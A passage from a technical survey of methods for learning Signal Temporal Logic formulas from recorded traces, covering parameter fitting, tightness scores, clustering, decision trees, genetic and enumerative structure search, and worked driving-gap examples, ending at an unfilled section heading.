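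For the template above, any τ works when p is at most 18 m, but p above 18 m and up to 22 m needs τ ≥ (p − 11)/3. For example, p = 20 m needs τ to be at least 3 s, and p = 22 m needs at least 3⅔ s. The upper step of the staircase is now a slope, so there are infinitely many equally tight formulas to choose from.

The method takes a lot of computation because eliminating a variable means comparing each of its lower bounds with each of its upper bounds. With n of each, this can produce n² inequalities, and each further operator can square the number again. For k samples and m nested operators, the worst case is k^(2^m) inequalities, which is over 4 billion for 16 samples and three operators.

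Asarin and colleagues tried the method on a stabilisation template with three nested operators and three parameters: whenever the signal reaches p, it must drop below p within one time bound and stay below it for another. With 8 samples, the computation took 3 seconds and returned 4,219 inequalities. With 16, it took 84 seconds and returned 37,709, and with 32 it hadn't finished after ten minutes. At ten samples a second, 32 samples cover about three seconds of driving. The team used an untuned general-purpose tool, so faster times are possible. *Efficient parametric identification for STL* (Bakhirkin, Ferrère and Maler, 2018) later replaced quantifier elimination with an algorithm that works through the formula piece by piece and tracks how the set of valid parameters changes over time.

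### Polarity and box search

Another approach takes less computation and needs only a monitor. It evaluates the formula on the trace with some parameter values, then uses the result to choose the next values to try. To make this search efficient, Asarin and colleagues require each parameter to have a polarity, which is positive if raising the parameter makes the formula easier to satisfy and negative if it makes the formula harder to satisfy. In our template, τ has positive polarity because a longer window gives the gap more time to recover, and p has negative polarity. Under "always", a longer window makes the formula harder to satisfy because the condition must hold for longer.

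If every parameter has a polarity, the template is monotone, and a single monitor call settles a whole box of values. Suppose the search covers τ from 0 to 5 s and p from 10 to 30 m. A call at τ = 2.5 s and p = 20 m fails on the six samples. Every pair with a smaller τ and a larger p is stricter, so it fails too, which rules out a quarter of the search area. A call at τ = 0 s and p = 15 m succeeds, so every p up to 15 m works for every τ, which settles another quarter. The search then concentrates on the area between the known successes and the known failures, whose size limits the error in the current answer.

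Asarin and colleagues used this method to approximate the domain of their stabilisation template on all 1,024 samples of the signal. Each call is fast, but the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of parameters. On a grid with 100 steps per parameter, the boundary of the domain can pass through up to 199 cells with two parameters and almost 30,000 with three.

Often the user needs only one point on the boundary. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Deshmukh and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Clustering and Learning for Time-Series Data*, find one by ranking the parameters and bisecting the range of each in turn. If p comes first, the search finds the largest p that works with at least one τ, 22 m, and then the smallest τ that works with that p, 3 s. If τ comes first, the search returns τ = 0 s and p = 18 m. Locating p to within 0.1 m in a 20 m range takes eight calls. The method is fast, but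 the user's ranking, not the recording, determines which corner it finds.

Some useful templates aren't monotone. One example is "at some point the gap is at most h, and within 1 s it is at least h", which describes a gap that recovers through the level h. On the six-sample trace, this holds for h = 15 but fails for h = 10, because the gap never gets that small, and for h = 31, because it never gets that large. Bisection could therefore miss the valid values. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suggest replacing the two occurrences of h with separate parameters, which makes the template monotone. But the new template describes a rise from one level to another, and the search has an extra dimension.

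### Following the gradient

When a template has many parameters, a program can treat robustness as a function of them and repeatedly adjust them all in the direction that improves some objective. People train neural networks the same way, and the same software can compute the derivatives.

The minimum and maximum in the robustness rules make gradient-based fitting difficult. The robustness of "always" depends only on the lowest sample, so its gradient contains no information about the others and jumps when a different sample becomes the lowest. Gradient methods therefore use smooth substitutes. One replaces the minimum with a weighted average in which a value x gets the weight e^(−κx), so low values count most. As κ grows, the average approaches the true minimum. For the gap trace, whose minimum is 14 m, the average is 18.2 m with κ = 0.1 and 14.3 m with κ = 1.

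A smoothed robustness value can have the wrong sign. With κ = 1, the formula G[0,5] (d ≥ 14.2) gets a value of about +0.1, although the trace violates it by 0.2 m. Practitioners usually start with a low κ, for a smoother search, and raise it as the search proceeds. Checking the final formula with an ordinary monitor is still wise.

The software library stlcg, by Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone, made this kind of fitting easy for thresholds, but Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues note that it can't fit time bounds. Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues (2025) explain in *STLCG++* that stlcg reads a trace backwards, one sample at a time, and stores what it needs in a memory whose size depends on the time window. Changing the window changes the structure of the computation, so the computation can't be differentiated with respect to the time bounds.

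Sampling also makes time bounds hard to fit with gradient methods. In the table above, the largest valid p is 18 m for every τ below 3 s and jumps to 22 m at 3 s. The slope with respect to τ is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. If a gradient method started at τ = 1 s, the slope there wouldn't indicate that a longer window would help.

STLCG++ addresses both problems with a mask, a list of weights that marks which samples lie inside the window. In an ordinary mask, each weight is 0 or 1. Kapoor and colleagues give the mask soft edges, so that the weight of sample i is

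max(σ(c(i − aT)) − σ(c(i − bT)) − ε, 0).

Here a and b are the start and end of the window as fractions of a recording with T samples, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The number c sets how steep the window's edges are, and ε is a small tolerance. Moving b now changes the weights gradually, so the robustness has a usable slope with respect to b. As with κ, the edges start soft and get steeper during the search.

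Kapoor and colleagues tested the fitting of time bounds on noisy artificial signals with 20 samples each. The signals were 1 between 23% and 59% of the way through and 0 elsewhere, and the task was to find the longest window in which they always stay above 0. The program minimised the average violation plus a penalty for short windows. It found the right window, to within the noise, after 5,000 steps, which took well under a second in total.

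This is a modest test, because a signal with 20 samples has only 190 windows that start and end on a sample, and a program could try them all. Kapoor and colleagues suggest a rough search over many windows followed by gradient steps from the best ones, because a gradient search can get stuck in a local optimum. Their library is well suited to this, as it evaluated 90,000 windows on a 20-sample signal in about 2 milliseconds. Its main drawback is memory use, which grows with the square of the number of samples for "always" and "eventually" and with the cube for "until". Their speed tests stopped at 512 samples, about 20 seconds at the frame rate of highD. The objective also balances violations against window length, so some traces may slightly violate the formula with the best-scoring window.

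### Why loose formulas win, and how tightness corrects this

The result depends on what the search optimises, whichever method it uses. When there are labelled positive and negative examples, the obvious goal is a formula that separates them. Recorded traffic usually contains only positive examples, and unlike a simulator, it can't generate counterexamples for refitting.

Choosing the parameters that give the highest robustness favors loose bounds over tight ones. For G[0,5] (d ≥ p) on the gap trace, the robustness is 14 − p, which is 2 at p = 12, 11 at p = 3 and 114 at p = −100. *TeLEx* (Jha, Tiwari and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a car slows to a speed of 8 in a turn. The statement that it slows to at most 1,000 has a robustness of 992, while the statement that it slows to at most 8 has a robustness of 0.

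One remedy is to look for parameter values that bring the robustness as close to zero as possible. Jha and colleagues point out two drawbacks. The absolute value of robustness has a kink at zero, where the solution lies, and gradient methods handle this badly. A robustness close to zero can also be negative, which means the trace violates the formula. This happens at p = 14.01, where the robustness is −0.01.

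TeLEx therefore replaces the robustness r of each predicate with a peak function,

P(r) = 1/(r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r).

P is negative when r is negative, rises to a sharp peak at a small positive r, and falls towards zero as r grows. A larger β moves the peak closer to r = 0. The usual minimum and maximum rules then combine these values. The table compares the two scores for G[0,5] (d ≥ p) on the gap trace, with β = 10 and no adjustment for time.

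| p (m) | Robustness | Tightness score |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 114 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.056 |
| 13.99 | 0.01 | 0.062 |
| 14.1 | −0.1 | −0.72 |

Robustness is highest for the useless formula at the top, whereas the tightness score rises until p is almost 14 and then turns negative.

TeLEx corrects separately for time bounds by multiplying the score of an "always" formula by a factor that grows with the length of the window, and the score of an "eventually" formula by one that shrinks with it. The parameter γ controls how strongly window length affects these factors. The miner then searches for the formula parameters that maximise the lowest score among all the traces. The choice of β and γ affects which of several equally tight formulas it returns. On the gap trace, a large enough γ leads to the 18 m corner, because that corner has the shortest window. As future work,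 Jha and colleagues suggest letting users specify which parameters to tighten.

The score is less dependable for "eventually" because the miner then takes the largest P in the window, so a threshold can score well just by lying slightly below some sample. With τ = 5 s on the gap trace, p = 13.8 scores the same as p = 21.8, although the formula holds up to 22 m. This is consistent with the guarantee from Jha and colleagues, who prove only that the formula is tight to within its ordinary robustness, which here is 8.2 m for p = 13.8 and 0.2 m for p = 21.8. Users of the method should therefore also check the robustness of the result.

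Jha and colleagues first tested TeLEx on a known curve, t sin(t²), with templates that set an upper and a lower bound for each second. With up to 24 parameters, the learned bounds had a robustness between 0.02 and 0.12. A search without gradients was 30 to 100 times slower and did not finish within an hour with more than 18 parameters.

Their driving data came from the online education company Udacity. It covers 221 seconds of an instrumented car driving on El Camino Real, a main road near San Francisco, and contains over 13,000 samples. They wrote five templates, each with one unknown threshold a. The units below are those of the dataset.

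| Whenever | Requirement | Fitted a |
|---|---|---|
| Steering angle is beyond ±0.2 | Speed at most a | 22.01 |
| Torque is beyond ±1.6 | Speed at most a | 23.64 |
| Steering angle is at least 0.06 | Torque at least a | −1.06 |
| Steering angle is at most −0.06 | Torque at most a | 1.25 |
| Torque is at most 0 | Steering angle at most a within a short fixed time | 0.01 |

Each fit took between 5 and 47 seconds, and the robustness was never above 0.005, so all five formulas are very tight. But the fitting problems were easy. For example, the tight speed limit for turns is the highest speed in any sample with a large steering angle, which a spreadsheet could find. Jha and colleagues fixed all the time bounds in advance, so the driving experiment doesn't test how well the method fits them.

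It also uses only one short drive, with no second recording to check the formulas against. Jha and colleagues suggest extracting such relations from good manual driving and then enforcing them on autonomous cars, but someone would first have to establish that the driving was good. The torque limits for the two steering directions, 1.06 and 1.25, may differ only because of the bends on that stretch of road. A slightly faster turn on another day would violate the fitted speed limit, and the likelihood of this depends on how much data was used in the fit.

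### Unlabelled recordings

Tight fitting treats every trace as acceptable, so one dangerous driver can set the threshold for everyone. *Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jones, Kong and Belta, 2014) drops this assumption. Its method learns an STL formula for normal behaviour from unlabelled traces and flags any trace that violates the formula as an anomaly.

Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues describe the objective, which adapts the one-class support vector machine, a standard method for drawing a boundary around most of a dataset. The formula should flag few traces, separate the flagged traces from the rest by a wide margin, and not be so loose that the normal traces satisfy it with a lot of room to spare. Without the last requirement, the formula "true" would score best, because it flags nothing.

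Suppose the closest approaches in ten recordings are 3, 14, 15, 15, 16, 17, 18, 18, 19 and 20 m. If all ten must satisfy a formula that sets a minimum distance, its threshold can be at most 3 m. A one-class learner can treat the first recording as an outlier and set the threshold in the wide gap between 3 and 14 m.

This works only if anomalies are rare and look different from normal behaviour. If four of the ten drivers had come within 5 m, leaving them out would have flagged 40% of the data, so the learner would probably have treated tailgating as normal. A person still has to judge whether an unusual trace is also unsafe.

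The logical clustering method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues groups traces without dividing them into normal and abnormal. The user supplies a monotone template, and the program uses the ranking and bisection described earlier to reduce each trace to one point on the boundary of its validity domain. An ordinary clustering algorithm then groups the points, so traces that satisfy similar versions of the template end up together even if their curves look quite different.

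Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues illustrate this with seven traces of a lane-change controller. The template measures how far the car overshoots its intended path after the change, and how soon. The traces fall into three groups: cars that followed the path with a small overshoot, cars that overshot by a lot, and cars that failed to follow the path at all. Dynamic time warping, a popular alternative, stretches two curves in time to measure how well their shapes match. It grouped a car that overshot by a lot with one that overshot slightly, because the two had behaved alike before the lane change.

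The program turns a group into a formula by drawing a box around the group's points. If the template is G[0,5] (d ≥ p) and a group has closest approaches of at least 12 m and below 18 m, the formula is G[0,5] (d ≥ 12) ∧ ¬G[0,5] (d ≥ 18). The method is similar for templates with more parameters, and the formulas stay fairly short because a template with n parameters has to be repeated at most n + 1 times. Boxes can overlap, so a trace may belong to two groups.

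Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used the method to look for aggressive lane changing in the US-101 recordings. Of 4,824 vehicles, 896 changed lanes at least once. The template measured how long each of these 896 vehicles stayed in lanes 2, 3 and 4 before moving on. The largest of the eight resulting clusters contained 626 vehicles whose drivers moved to an adjacent lane and never went back. Another contained 12 vehicles whose drivers wove between all three lanes, and one contained a single vehicle.

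Three clusters were ambiguous. One, with 115 vehicles, covered every stay of up to 78 seconds in lane 4. It included a driver who spent about a minute there and another who overtook a car and soon left the lane. The researchers had to split the cluster again with a one-class support vector machine, and they interpreted the short stays as aggressive. The template doesn't include speeds or gaps, so it can't distinguish a driver who cuts in from one who changes lanes quickly because there is plenty of room.

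The researchers also applied the method to recordings of a prototype diesel engine. They cut the recordings into more than 2 million one-second windows and used an overshoot template to obtain five groups. Two of the groups could reasonably count as overshoots, one soon after the target value changed and one later. An engineer who expected a single kind of overshoot might have missed the later one.

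Reducing a trace to a single point discards part of its validity domain. The six-sample trace becomes either (0 s, 18 m) or (3 s, 22 m), depending on the ranking of the parameters, so the ranking can change which traces are grouped together. A follow-up, *Time Series Learning using Monotonic Logical Properties* (2018), does not rank the parameters. According to Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues, it compares the entire boundaries of two validity domains using the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point on either boundary to the nearest point on the other.

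### Gold's theorem and the role of the template

All these methods have to choose among the many formulas that fit a set of positive examples. A paper in *Formal Methods in Computer-Aided Design 2020* therefore argues that a learner needs the desired degree of tightness as an input. Gold's work on language learning shows that more data would not remove the need to choose.

In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), Gold considered a learner that receives an endless series of positive examples and guesses the language after each one. The learner succeeds if its guess eventually becomes correct and never changes again. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite language.

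In the proof, we show the learner examples from a small finite language until it guesses that language, which it must eventually do because that language may be the right one. We then add a new example and wait until it guesses the larger finite language, and so on. If the examples together make up the infinite language, the learner changes its guess infinitely often and never settles on the right answer. In mining, the traces that satisfy a formula correspond to the language, so a miner that considers both general rules and formulas that list particular traces faces the same difficulty.

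Jha and colleagues mention that James Horning and Dana Angluin showed how to avoid the theorem's limit. A learner can succeed with probability one if the examples are random draws from a distribution associated with the language. In traffic, a miner that succeeded in this sense would identify the range of actual driving, good and bad.

Templates avoid the theorem by excluding most candidate formulas. Suppose the only unknown is p in G[0,5] (d ≥ p), and p can take values from 0 to 50 m in steps of 0.1 m. That leaves 501 formulas, none of which describes a finite set of traces, so the miner can always choose the strictest one that fits. If the right formula is among them and the closest permitted approach eventually occurs in the data, the miner will find that formula and keep it. Other restrictions have a similar purpose. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*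 (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) uses a logic of discrete steps and favours short formulas that permit as few traces as possible.

The person who writes the template assumes that it can express the right formula, and positive examples can't reveal that this assumption is false. Suppose every driver keeps a gap of at least two seconds, at speeds between 5 and 30 m/s. The smallest gap in the data will be about 10 m, from the slowest cars, so the miner will return G[0,5] (d ≥ 10). That gap is far too small at 30 m/s, but further recordings of the same careful drivers would all satisfy the formula, so they would never cause the miner to change it.

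## How is the structure of a formula found?

A single negative example can show that a template is wrong. For example, the template G[0,5] (d ≥ p) can't separate the careful drivers, who keep a gap of two seconds, from a driver whose recording is labelled unacceptable for following 15 m behind another car at 30 m/s. The template accepts this recording for every p up to 15 m, and any larger p also rejects the careful driver who follows at 10 m in slow traffic. The formula G[0,5] (v ≤ 15 ∨ d ≥ 30) does separate them, because a careful driver going faster than 15 m/s keeps more than 30 m. To find it, a miner has to change the formula's structure as well as its numbers.

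Most methods that learn structure treat the task as classification. They receive positive and negative traces and look for a short formula that the positive traces satisfy and the negative ones violate. Since some labels are usually wrong, a miner may accept the shortest formula that misclassifies at most a set fraction of the traces. The usual measure of length is the number of nodes in the formula's syntax tree, which has one node for each predicate and operator. The formula above has four nodes: "always", "or" and two predicates.

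### How hard the search is

The number of candidate formulas grows very quickly with length. In *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021) report that each additional node multiplies the number of LTL formulas without "until" by roughly seven. With a single true-or-false signal p, if p and "not p" each count as one node, there are 26 formulas with three nodes and about 4.3 million with ten. Many of them are equivalent, but a naive search does not identify the duplicates. In STL, each structure also has thresholds and time bounds to fit.

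Finding the smallest LTL formula that separates two sets of traces is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. According to Raha and colleagues, theoretical studies have shown that the problem is NP-hard even for very small fragments of the logic. This result concerns the worst case and the smallest formula. Finding some formula that separates the traces is easy, since a long one can list their differences. Practical methods therefore give something up, such as the guarantee of a minimal formula, part of the language, or the guarantee of finishing in time.

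### Ordered graphs and decision trees

In *Temporal Logic Inference for Classification and Prediction from Data* (2014), Kong, Jones and colleagues made one of the first attempts to find a formula's structure. They arranged candidate templates in a directed graph, ordered by which formulas are stricter. For example, "always d ≥ 12" is stricter than "eventually d ≥ 12" over the same window, because every trace that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. The search starts with simple templates and fits their parameters to the labelled traces. If none separates the classes well enough, it moves along the graph to larger templates that can fit the data at least as well. The order guides the search, but the graph still grows quickly, and it covers only a fragment of the logic, one designed for statements of cause and effect.

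Bombara, Vasile and colleagues (2016) instead built decision trees in *A Decision Tree Approach to Data Classification Using Signal Temporal Logic*. Each node tests a trace with a small STL formula, usually one predicate under "always" or "eventually". Traces that pass the test go down one branch, and the rest go down the other. The learner picks the test that best separates the classes, then repeats the process in each branch.

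Suppose we have ten traces, five acceptable and five unacceptable, and the test is "eventually within 3 s, d ≤ 10".

| F[0,3] (d ≤ 10) | Unacceptable | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | 4 | 1 |
| Fails | 1 | 4 |

Information gain is a common way to score such a split. Before the split, the classes are evenly mixed, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Afterward, the ratio in each branch is 4 to 1, so the uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.722 bits, and the test gains 0.278 bits. Another test might hold for three unacceptable traces and no acceptable ones, leaving two unacceptable and five acceptable traces in the other branch. That split also puts two traces on the wrong side, but it gains 0.396 bits because one branch is pure, so the learner would choose it. Such scores are misleading when one class is very rare, as accidents are.

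If no test does better than the one in the table, the learner then splits the two branches. The acceptable driver who came within 10 m may have been moving slowly in a queue, in which case G[0,3] (v ≤ 5) separates that trace from the other four. The unacceptable driver who stayed further away may have been speeding, in which case F[0,3] (v ≥ 40) identifies that trace.

To turn the tree into a formula, we follow each path that ends in "acceptable", join its tests with "and", and negate every test that failed. Joining the paths with "or" then gives

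(F[0,3] (d ≤ 10) ∧ G[0,3] (v ≤ 5)) ∨ (G[0,3] (d > 10) ∧ G[0,3] (v < 40)).

This formula has 11 nodes. The equivalent formula (G[0,3] (v ≤ 5) ∨ G[0,3] (d > 10)) ∧ G[0,3] (v < 40) has eight, but a tree doesn't produce it directly because each path repeats the tests above it. The tree also overfits, since each of its two later tests was chosen to classify a single trace.

### The naval benchmark and the problem of order

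Structure learners are often compared on a synthetic dataset of ships approaching a port. It contains 2,000 tracks of 61 positions each. Half the tracks are normal, and the other half show one of two kinds of anomaly. Nenzi, Silvetti and colleagues (2017), in *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data*, ran the decision-tree software on this dataset. It's hard to see what a normal ship does from one of the resulting formulas, which had nine "always" and "eventually" clauses built from six different tests. One clause, for example, requires the first coordinate to stay below 19.8 between times 187 and 196.

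Their own method, ROGE, found a much simpler description:

(x₂ > 22.46) U[49,287] (x₁ ≤ 31.65).

A normal ship keeps its second coordinate above 22.46 until its first has dropped to 31.65. In one kind of anomalous ship, the second coordinate drops below 22.46 too early. In the other kind, it stays above 22.46 but the first coordinate never reaches 31.65. The formula describes an order of events, which the tree's tests can't express directly because each refers to a fixed time interval. Order also matters in driving, where checking the mirror before changing lanes is different from checking it afterwards, whatever the exact times.

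ROGE is a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly recombines the best ones. It works as follows:

1. Create an initial population of templates. Some are simple "always", "eventually" and "until" formulas, and the rest are random.
2. Fit the parameters of each template and score the result.
3. Keep the better half, after subtracting a penalty for length from each score.
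4. Create new templates, mostly by swapping parts of two formulas. At most about one time in ten, change a single formula instead, for instance by replacing "always" with "eventually".
5. Fit and score the new templates, merge them with the old ones, keep the best, and repeat from step 3.

Nenzi and colleagues report that the search can go wrong if the first generation contains only random formulas, without the simple ones.

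The score of a formula is the difference between the average robustness of the positive and negative traces, divided by the sum of the two standard deviations. For example, three acceptable drivers might have closest approaches of 14, 16 and 18 m, and three unacceptable ones 4, 6 and 8 m. For G[0,5] (d ≥ p), the average robustness is 16 − p for the acceptable drivers and 6 − p for the unacceptable ones, and both standard deviations are 1.63 m. The score is 10/3.27, or about 3.1, for any p. ROGE must therefore choose the threshold in a separate step, which shifts the predicates until the average robustness is above zero for the positive traces and below zero for the negative ones.

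Here that allows any p between 6 and 16 m. With p = 7, however, the unacceptable driver who came within 8 m satisfies the formula, because the method separates the averages but not necessarily every trace. The score is a good guide to which structure is promising, but the misclassified traces still need to be counted afterwards.

For templates with several parameters, ROGE uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the scores computed so far, estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are, and next tries the parameter values that could plausibly score highest. This reduces the number of evaluations, which matters when every template in every generation needs fitting.

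### Enumeration from short to long

A more direct approach is to try every template from shortest to longest, stopping at the first that classifies well enough. *Interpretable Classification of Time-Series Data Using Efficient Enumerative Techniques* (Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2020) uses this method. The result is the shortest formula that reaches the chosen accuracy, provided that the parameter fitting finds suitable values whenever they exist.

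The main difficulty is avoiding duplicate formulas. "Not always d > 10" means the same as "eventually d ≤ 10", and fitting both wastes time. The method computes a signature for each candidate, which is a list of the formula's robustness values on a fixed set of traces, and skips the candidate if its signature matches an earlier one. This takes much less computation than proving that two formulas are equivalent, but it can occasionally discard a formula that differs from an earlier one only on traces outside the set.

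Raha and colleagues find longer formulas by enumerating only building blocks and then combining them. These blocks, called directed formulas, list conditions that must occur in a given order. In one example, a robot has to visit an office and later a waste container. Given a negative trace in which the robot visits the container first, the search finds F(office ∧ F X container), where X means "at the next step". If two more negative traces show the robot crossing a wet area, the search finds a second block, G(¬wet). The first block rules out the trace with the wrong order, and the second rules out the other two. Since the positive trace satisfies both blocks, the algorithm joins them with "and".

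Raha and colleagues prove that, even with this restriction, every formula built from "eventually", "next", "and" and "or" can be written as a combination of directed formulas. For example, "p happens and q happens" becomes "p and then q, or q and then p", where "then" includes the same moment. Their algorithm is also anytime, meaning that it can usually return a working formula when time runs out and improve it if given longer. They report formulas an order of magnitude larger than earlier methods could construct. But the algorithm doesn't handle "until", and it works on true-or-false events, so someone must first choose the thresholds that turn sensor readings into events.

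### Replacing the discrete search with a continuous one

Enumeration and genetic search treat each structure as a separate object. The structure can also be made adjustable in small steps, so that numerical optimisation can find it together with the parameters.

TLINet, a neural network by Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), has layers that correspond to the parts of an STL formula. The first layer compares signals with thresholds, the next ones apply temporal operators over adjustable time windows, and the last combines the results with "and" and "or". Training determines which parts to use as well as the values of the thresholds and windows. The network uses smooth approximations of minimum and maximum like those used for parameter fitting. After training, its settings translate into an ordinary formula, unlike the weights of a standard neural network. The designer fixes the number and order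 of the layers, which limits the formula structures it can express.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data*, Saveri and Bortolussi (2024) compare formulas by their robustness on randomly generated signals. Two formulas count as similar if their robustness tends to be high on the same signals and low on the same signals. Comparing a formula with 1,000 reference formulas in this way gives it 1,000 coordinates, so formulas with similar meanings end up close together even if they are written differently.

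Bayesian optimisation then searches this space for a point that should separate the labelled traces well, using the same score as ROGE. A formula can't be calculated directly from a point's coordinates, so Saveri and Bortolussi store about 10 million short formulas with their coordinates and look up the nearest one. The program scores that formula on the real data, updates its model and picks the next point. Building the database took about 20 hours, but it only has to be built once because the random signals don't depend on the application.

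The database contains only coarsely spaced thresholds and time bounds. Before the search, the program rescales every signal to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the stored thresholds take ten evenly spaced values between −4 and 4. If recorded gaps have a standard deviation of 10 m, the available thresholds are almost 9 m apart. The time bounds are about a ninth of the recording apart, or 1.5 seconds for a typical highD track. The method can suggest a structure, but a safety engineer would want to refit the thresholds and time bounds.

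### Accuracy, length and run time

The published naval results are close together in accuracy but differ in the length of the formulas.

| Method | Figures from | Misclassified | Run time | Example formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, run by Nenzi and colleagues | 2017 | 1% | 144 s | Nine temporal clauses |
| ROGE | 2017 | 0% | 73 s | One "until" |
| Retrieval, by Saveri and Bortolussi | 2024 | 7% (see below) | 12 s | One "until" |

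Saveri and Bortolussi also quote 23 s for enumeration. These run times do not allow a fair comparison of the algorithms, because the 2017 figures come from a laptop, where the tree method ran in Matlab and ROGE in Java, while the retrieval method ran on a data-centre graphics processor.

The 7% error is doubtful. The same results include a recall of 1.00, meaning that the formula accepted every normal ship, and a precision of 0.97, meaning that 97% of the ships it accepted were normal. With equal numbers of normal and anomalous ships, these values imply an error of about 1.5%. Saveri and Bortolussi also write that their formulas never produce false positives, but a recall of 1 rules out only false negatives. This matters for driving because a false positive would be a dangerous recording that passes the check.

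The retrieval method found almost the same rule as ROGE, with thresholds of 23.19 and 32.56 instead of 22.46 and 31.65, which is encouraging because the two methods search quite differently. But the dataset is artificial and a one-line rule solves it, so results on it no longer separate good methods from very good ones. The other four datasets that Saveri and Bortolussi used are similarly easy, with errors of 3% or less.

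Nenzi and colleagues used a harder medical dataset of 288 breaths recorded from a patient on a ventilator, half of which were failed attempts to breathe in. ROGE misclassified 17% and the decision tree 23%, although the tree's result varied by 7 percentage points between test runs. ROGE's formula had two predicates, while the tree's formulas had about ten clauses on average. When they used complete breaths rescaled to the same duration, the errors fell to 5% and 7%. This approach needs the whole breath, so it can't give a warning while the breath is in progress. A monitor in a car would face the same trade-off between accuracy and early warning.

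### Learning from a dozen labelled tracks

The naval dataset has 2,000 labels, but an engineer who has just seen a risky manoeuvre may have only a few examples of it. *Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples* (Mell, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) presents Quivr, a system that starts with a few labelled tracks and selects more for the user to label where labels would help most. Its query language is closely related to STL. A query can require one pattern followed by another, and a track satisfies it if the track can be cut into two parts that match the patterns in order. For example, "in lane 1, then anything, then in lane 2" describes a turn at a junction.

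Quivr enumerates short query structures and works out which parameter values fit the labels. Suppose a positive track has speeds of 0.5 and then 0.8, a negative one has 0.9 and then 0.6, and the structure is "speed at least a, then speed at least b". The positive track requires a ≤ 0.5 and b ≤ 0.8. To exclude the negative track, b must also be greater than 0.6. Quivr finds such regions by directly calculating the parameter values at which a track starts or stops matching, using minimum and maximum rules like those for robustness. On a graphics processor, this was on average five times faster than finding the same values by bisection.

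Many queries usually fit the first few labels. Quivr then asks the user to label the track on which the remaining queries are most evenly split, and discards the queries that misclassify it. Mell and colleagues tested this on 17 tasks, ten of them involving cars filmed by fixed traffic cameras in Tokyo and Warsaw. They began each task with 2 positive and 10 negative tracks, then added 25 labels. The final F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect query, was above 0.9 on 15 tasks. On the naval data it reached 1.00 after only five added labels.

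Choosing which tracks to label made a large difference on some driving tasks. For one car staying close to another in the next lane, the final score was 1.00, compared with 0.12 when additional tracks were chosen at random. But for a car turning into a lane where another car is driving, the score fell from 0.60 to 0.18 as labels were added, while random selection reached 0.78. The search allowed only three predicates and the correct query for this task has four, but that limit can't fully explain the poor result, because it also excluded the correct query for the close-driving task.

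Mell and colleagues wrote the queries that produced the labels in the driving tasks, so the labels were perfectly consistent. People labeling traffic videos by watching them would be inconsistent at times.

### When the traces themselves are wrong

Methods that tolerate labelling mistakes usually assume that the recordings are correct. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, drop this assumption for LTL. They pair each observed trace with a group of possible true traces that differ from it in at most k true-or-false values. The learner searches for a short formula that correctly classifies at least one trace in each group, but the formula may fail on a set fraction of the groups.

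In one experiment, the true rule for an air-conditioning system was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. After Fahim and colleagues corrupted the traces, their method returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied" in three of four tests. This formula leaves out the temperature and reverses the implication, so a system that never turns on satisfies it. The same mistake in driving would be to learn "whenever the car brakes, there is an obstacle ahead", which a car that never brakes satisfies, instead of "whenever there is an obstacle ahead, the car brakes".

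Six further tests with other formulas often gave results closer to the truth than those of an existing method, but the learned formula did not match the original in any of the ten tests. Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary. The groups also grow quickly. A trace with 100 samples and five predicates has almost 21 million possible versions with up to three errors. Errors in driving data also tend to come in runs, because a camera overlap that makes a gap look larger can change "d ≥ 12" from false to true for many consecutive frames. Counting each change separately makes such an error look much less likely than it is.

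### Learning the vocabulary along with the formula

For all these methods, the user supplies the predicates, or at least the signals to build them from. The method in *Mining Beyond the Bools* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) also learns how the variables change over time. A synthesis program searches for a function that produces the values after each step from the values before it. If a coordinate goes from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3, the program returns "add 1". It merges steps that the same function can account for. An ordinary miner then looks for temporal rules over these functions and over comparisons between variables.

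The tests used simple grid games, not sensor data. In one game, a player has to reach a goal without falling into any of three holes. From two successful traces and two failures, the miner learned the goal correctly, but its safety rule was that the player must never move upwards. This rule fitted all four traces, but a controller built from it moved the player into a hole, which provided another negative trace. The next rule covered two of the holes, and after one more fall the miner produced a rule that covered all three.

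The controllers produced from 12 successful and 12 failed traces won on all 50 unseen boards. The best imitation-learning method, which copies the recorded player's moves, won on 42 after training on 1,000 traces. The mined rule carried over to new boards because it compares the player's position with the positions of the holes. When Kouteili and colleagues instead gave a miner the individual binary digits of the coordinates, it returned formulas such as "eventually bit 1 of x is true", which separate the traces but mean nothing to a person.

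More traces didn't help when they all came from the same situation. In a second game, the player has to walk round a cliff. When the miner trained on a board where the cliff was one cell high, its controller won on only 17 of 50 boards with other dimensions, whether it had four training traces of each kind or 20. Training on varied boards raised the number of wins to 50. On the original board, "in the bottom row" and "at the height of the cliff" meant the same thing, so no number of traces from it could reveal which one mattered. Recordings from a single stretch of motorway could mislead a miner in the same way, and nobody can deploy a bad rule on a motorway just to obtain the missing negative example.

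### Language models as proposers of structure

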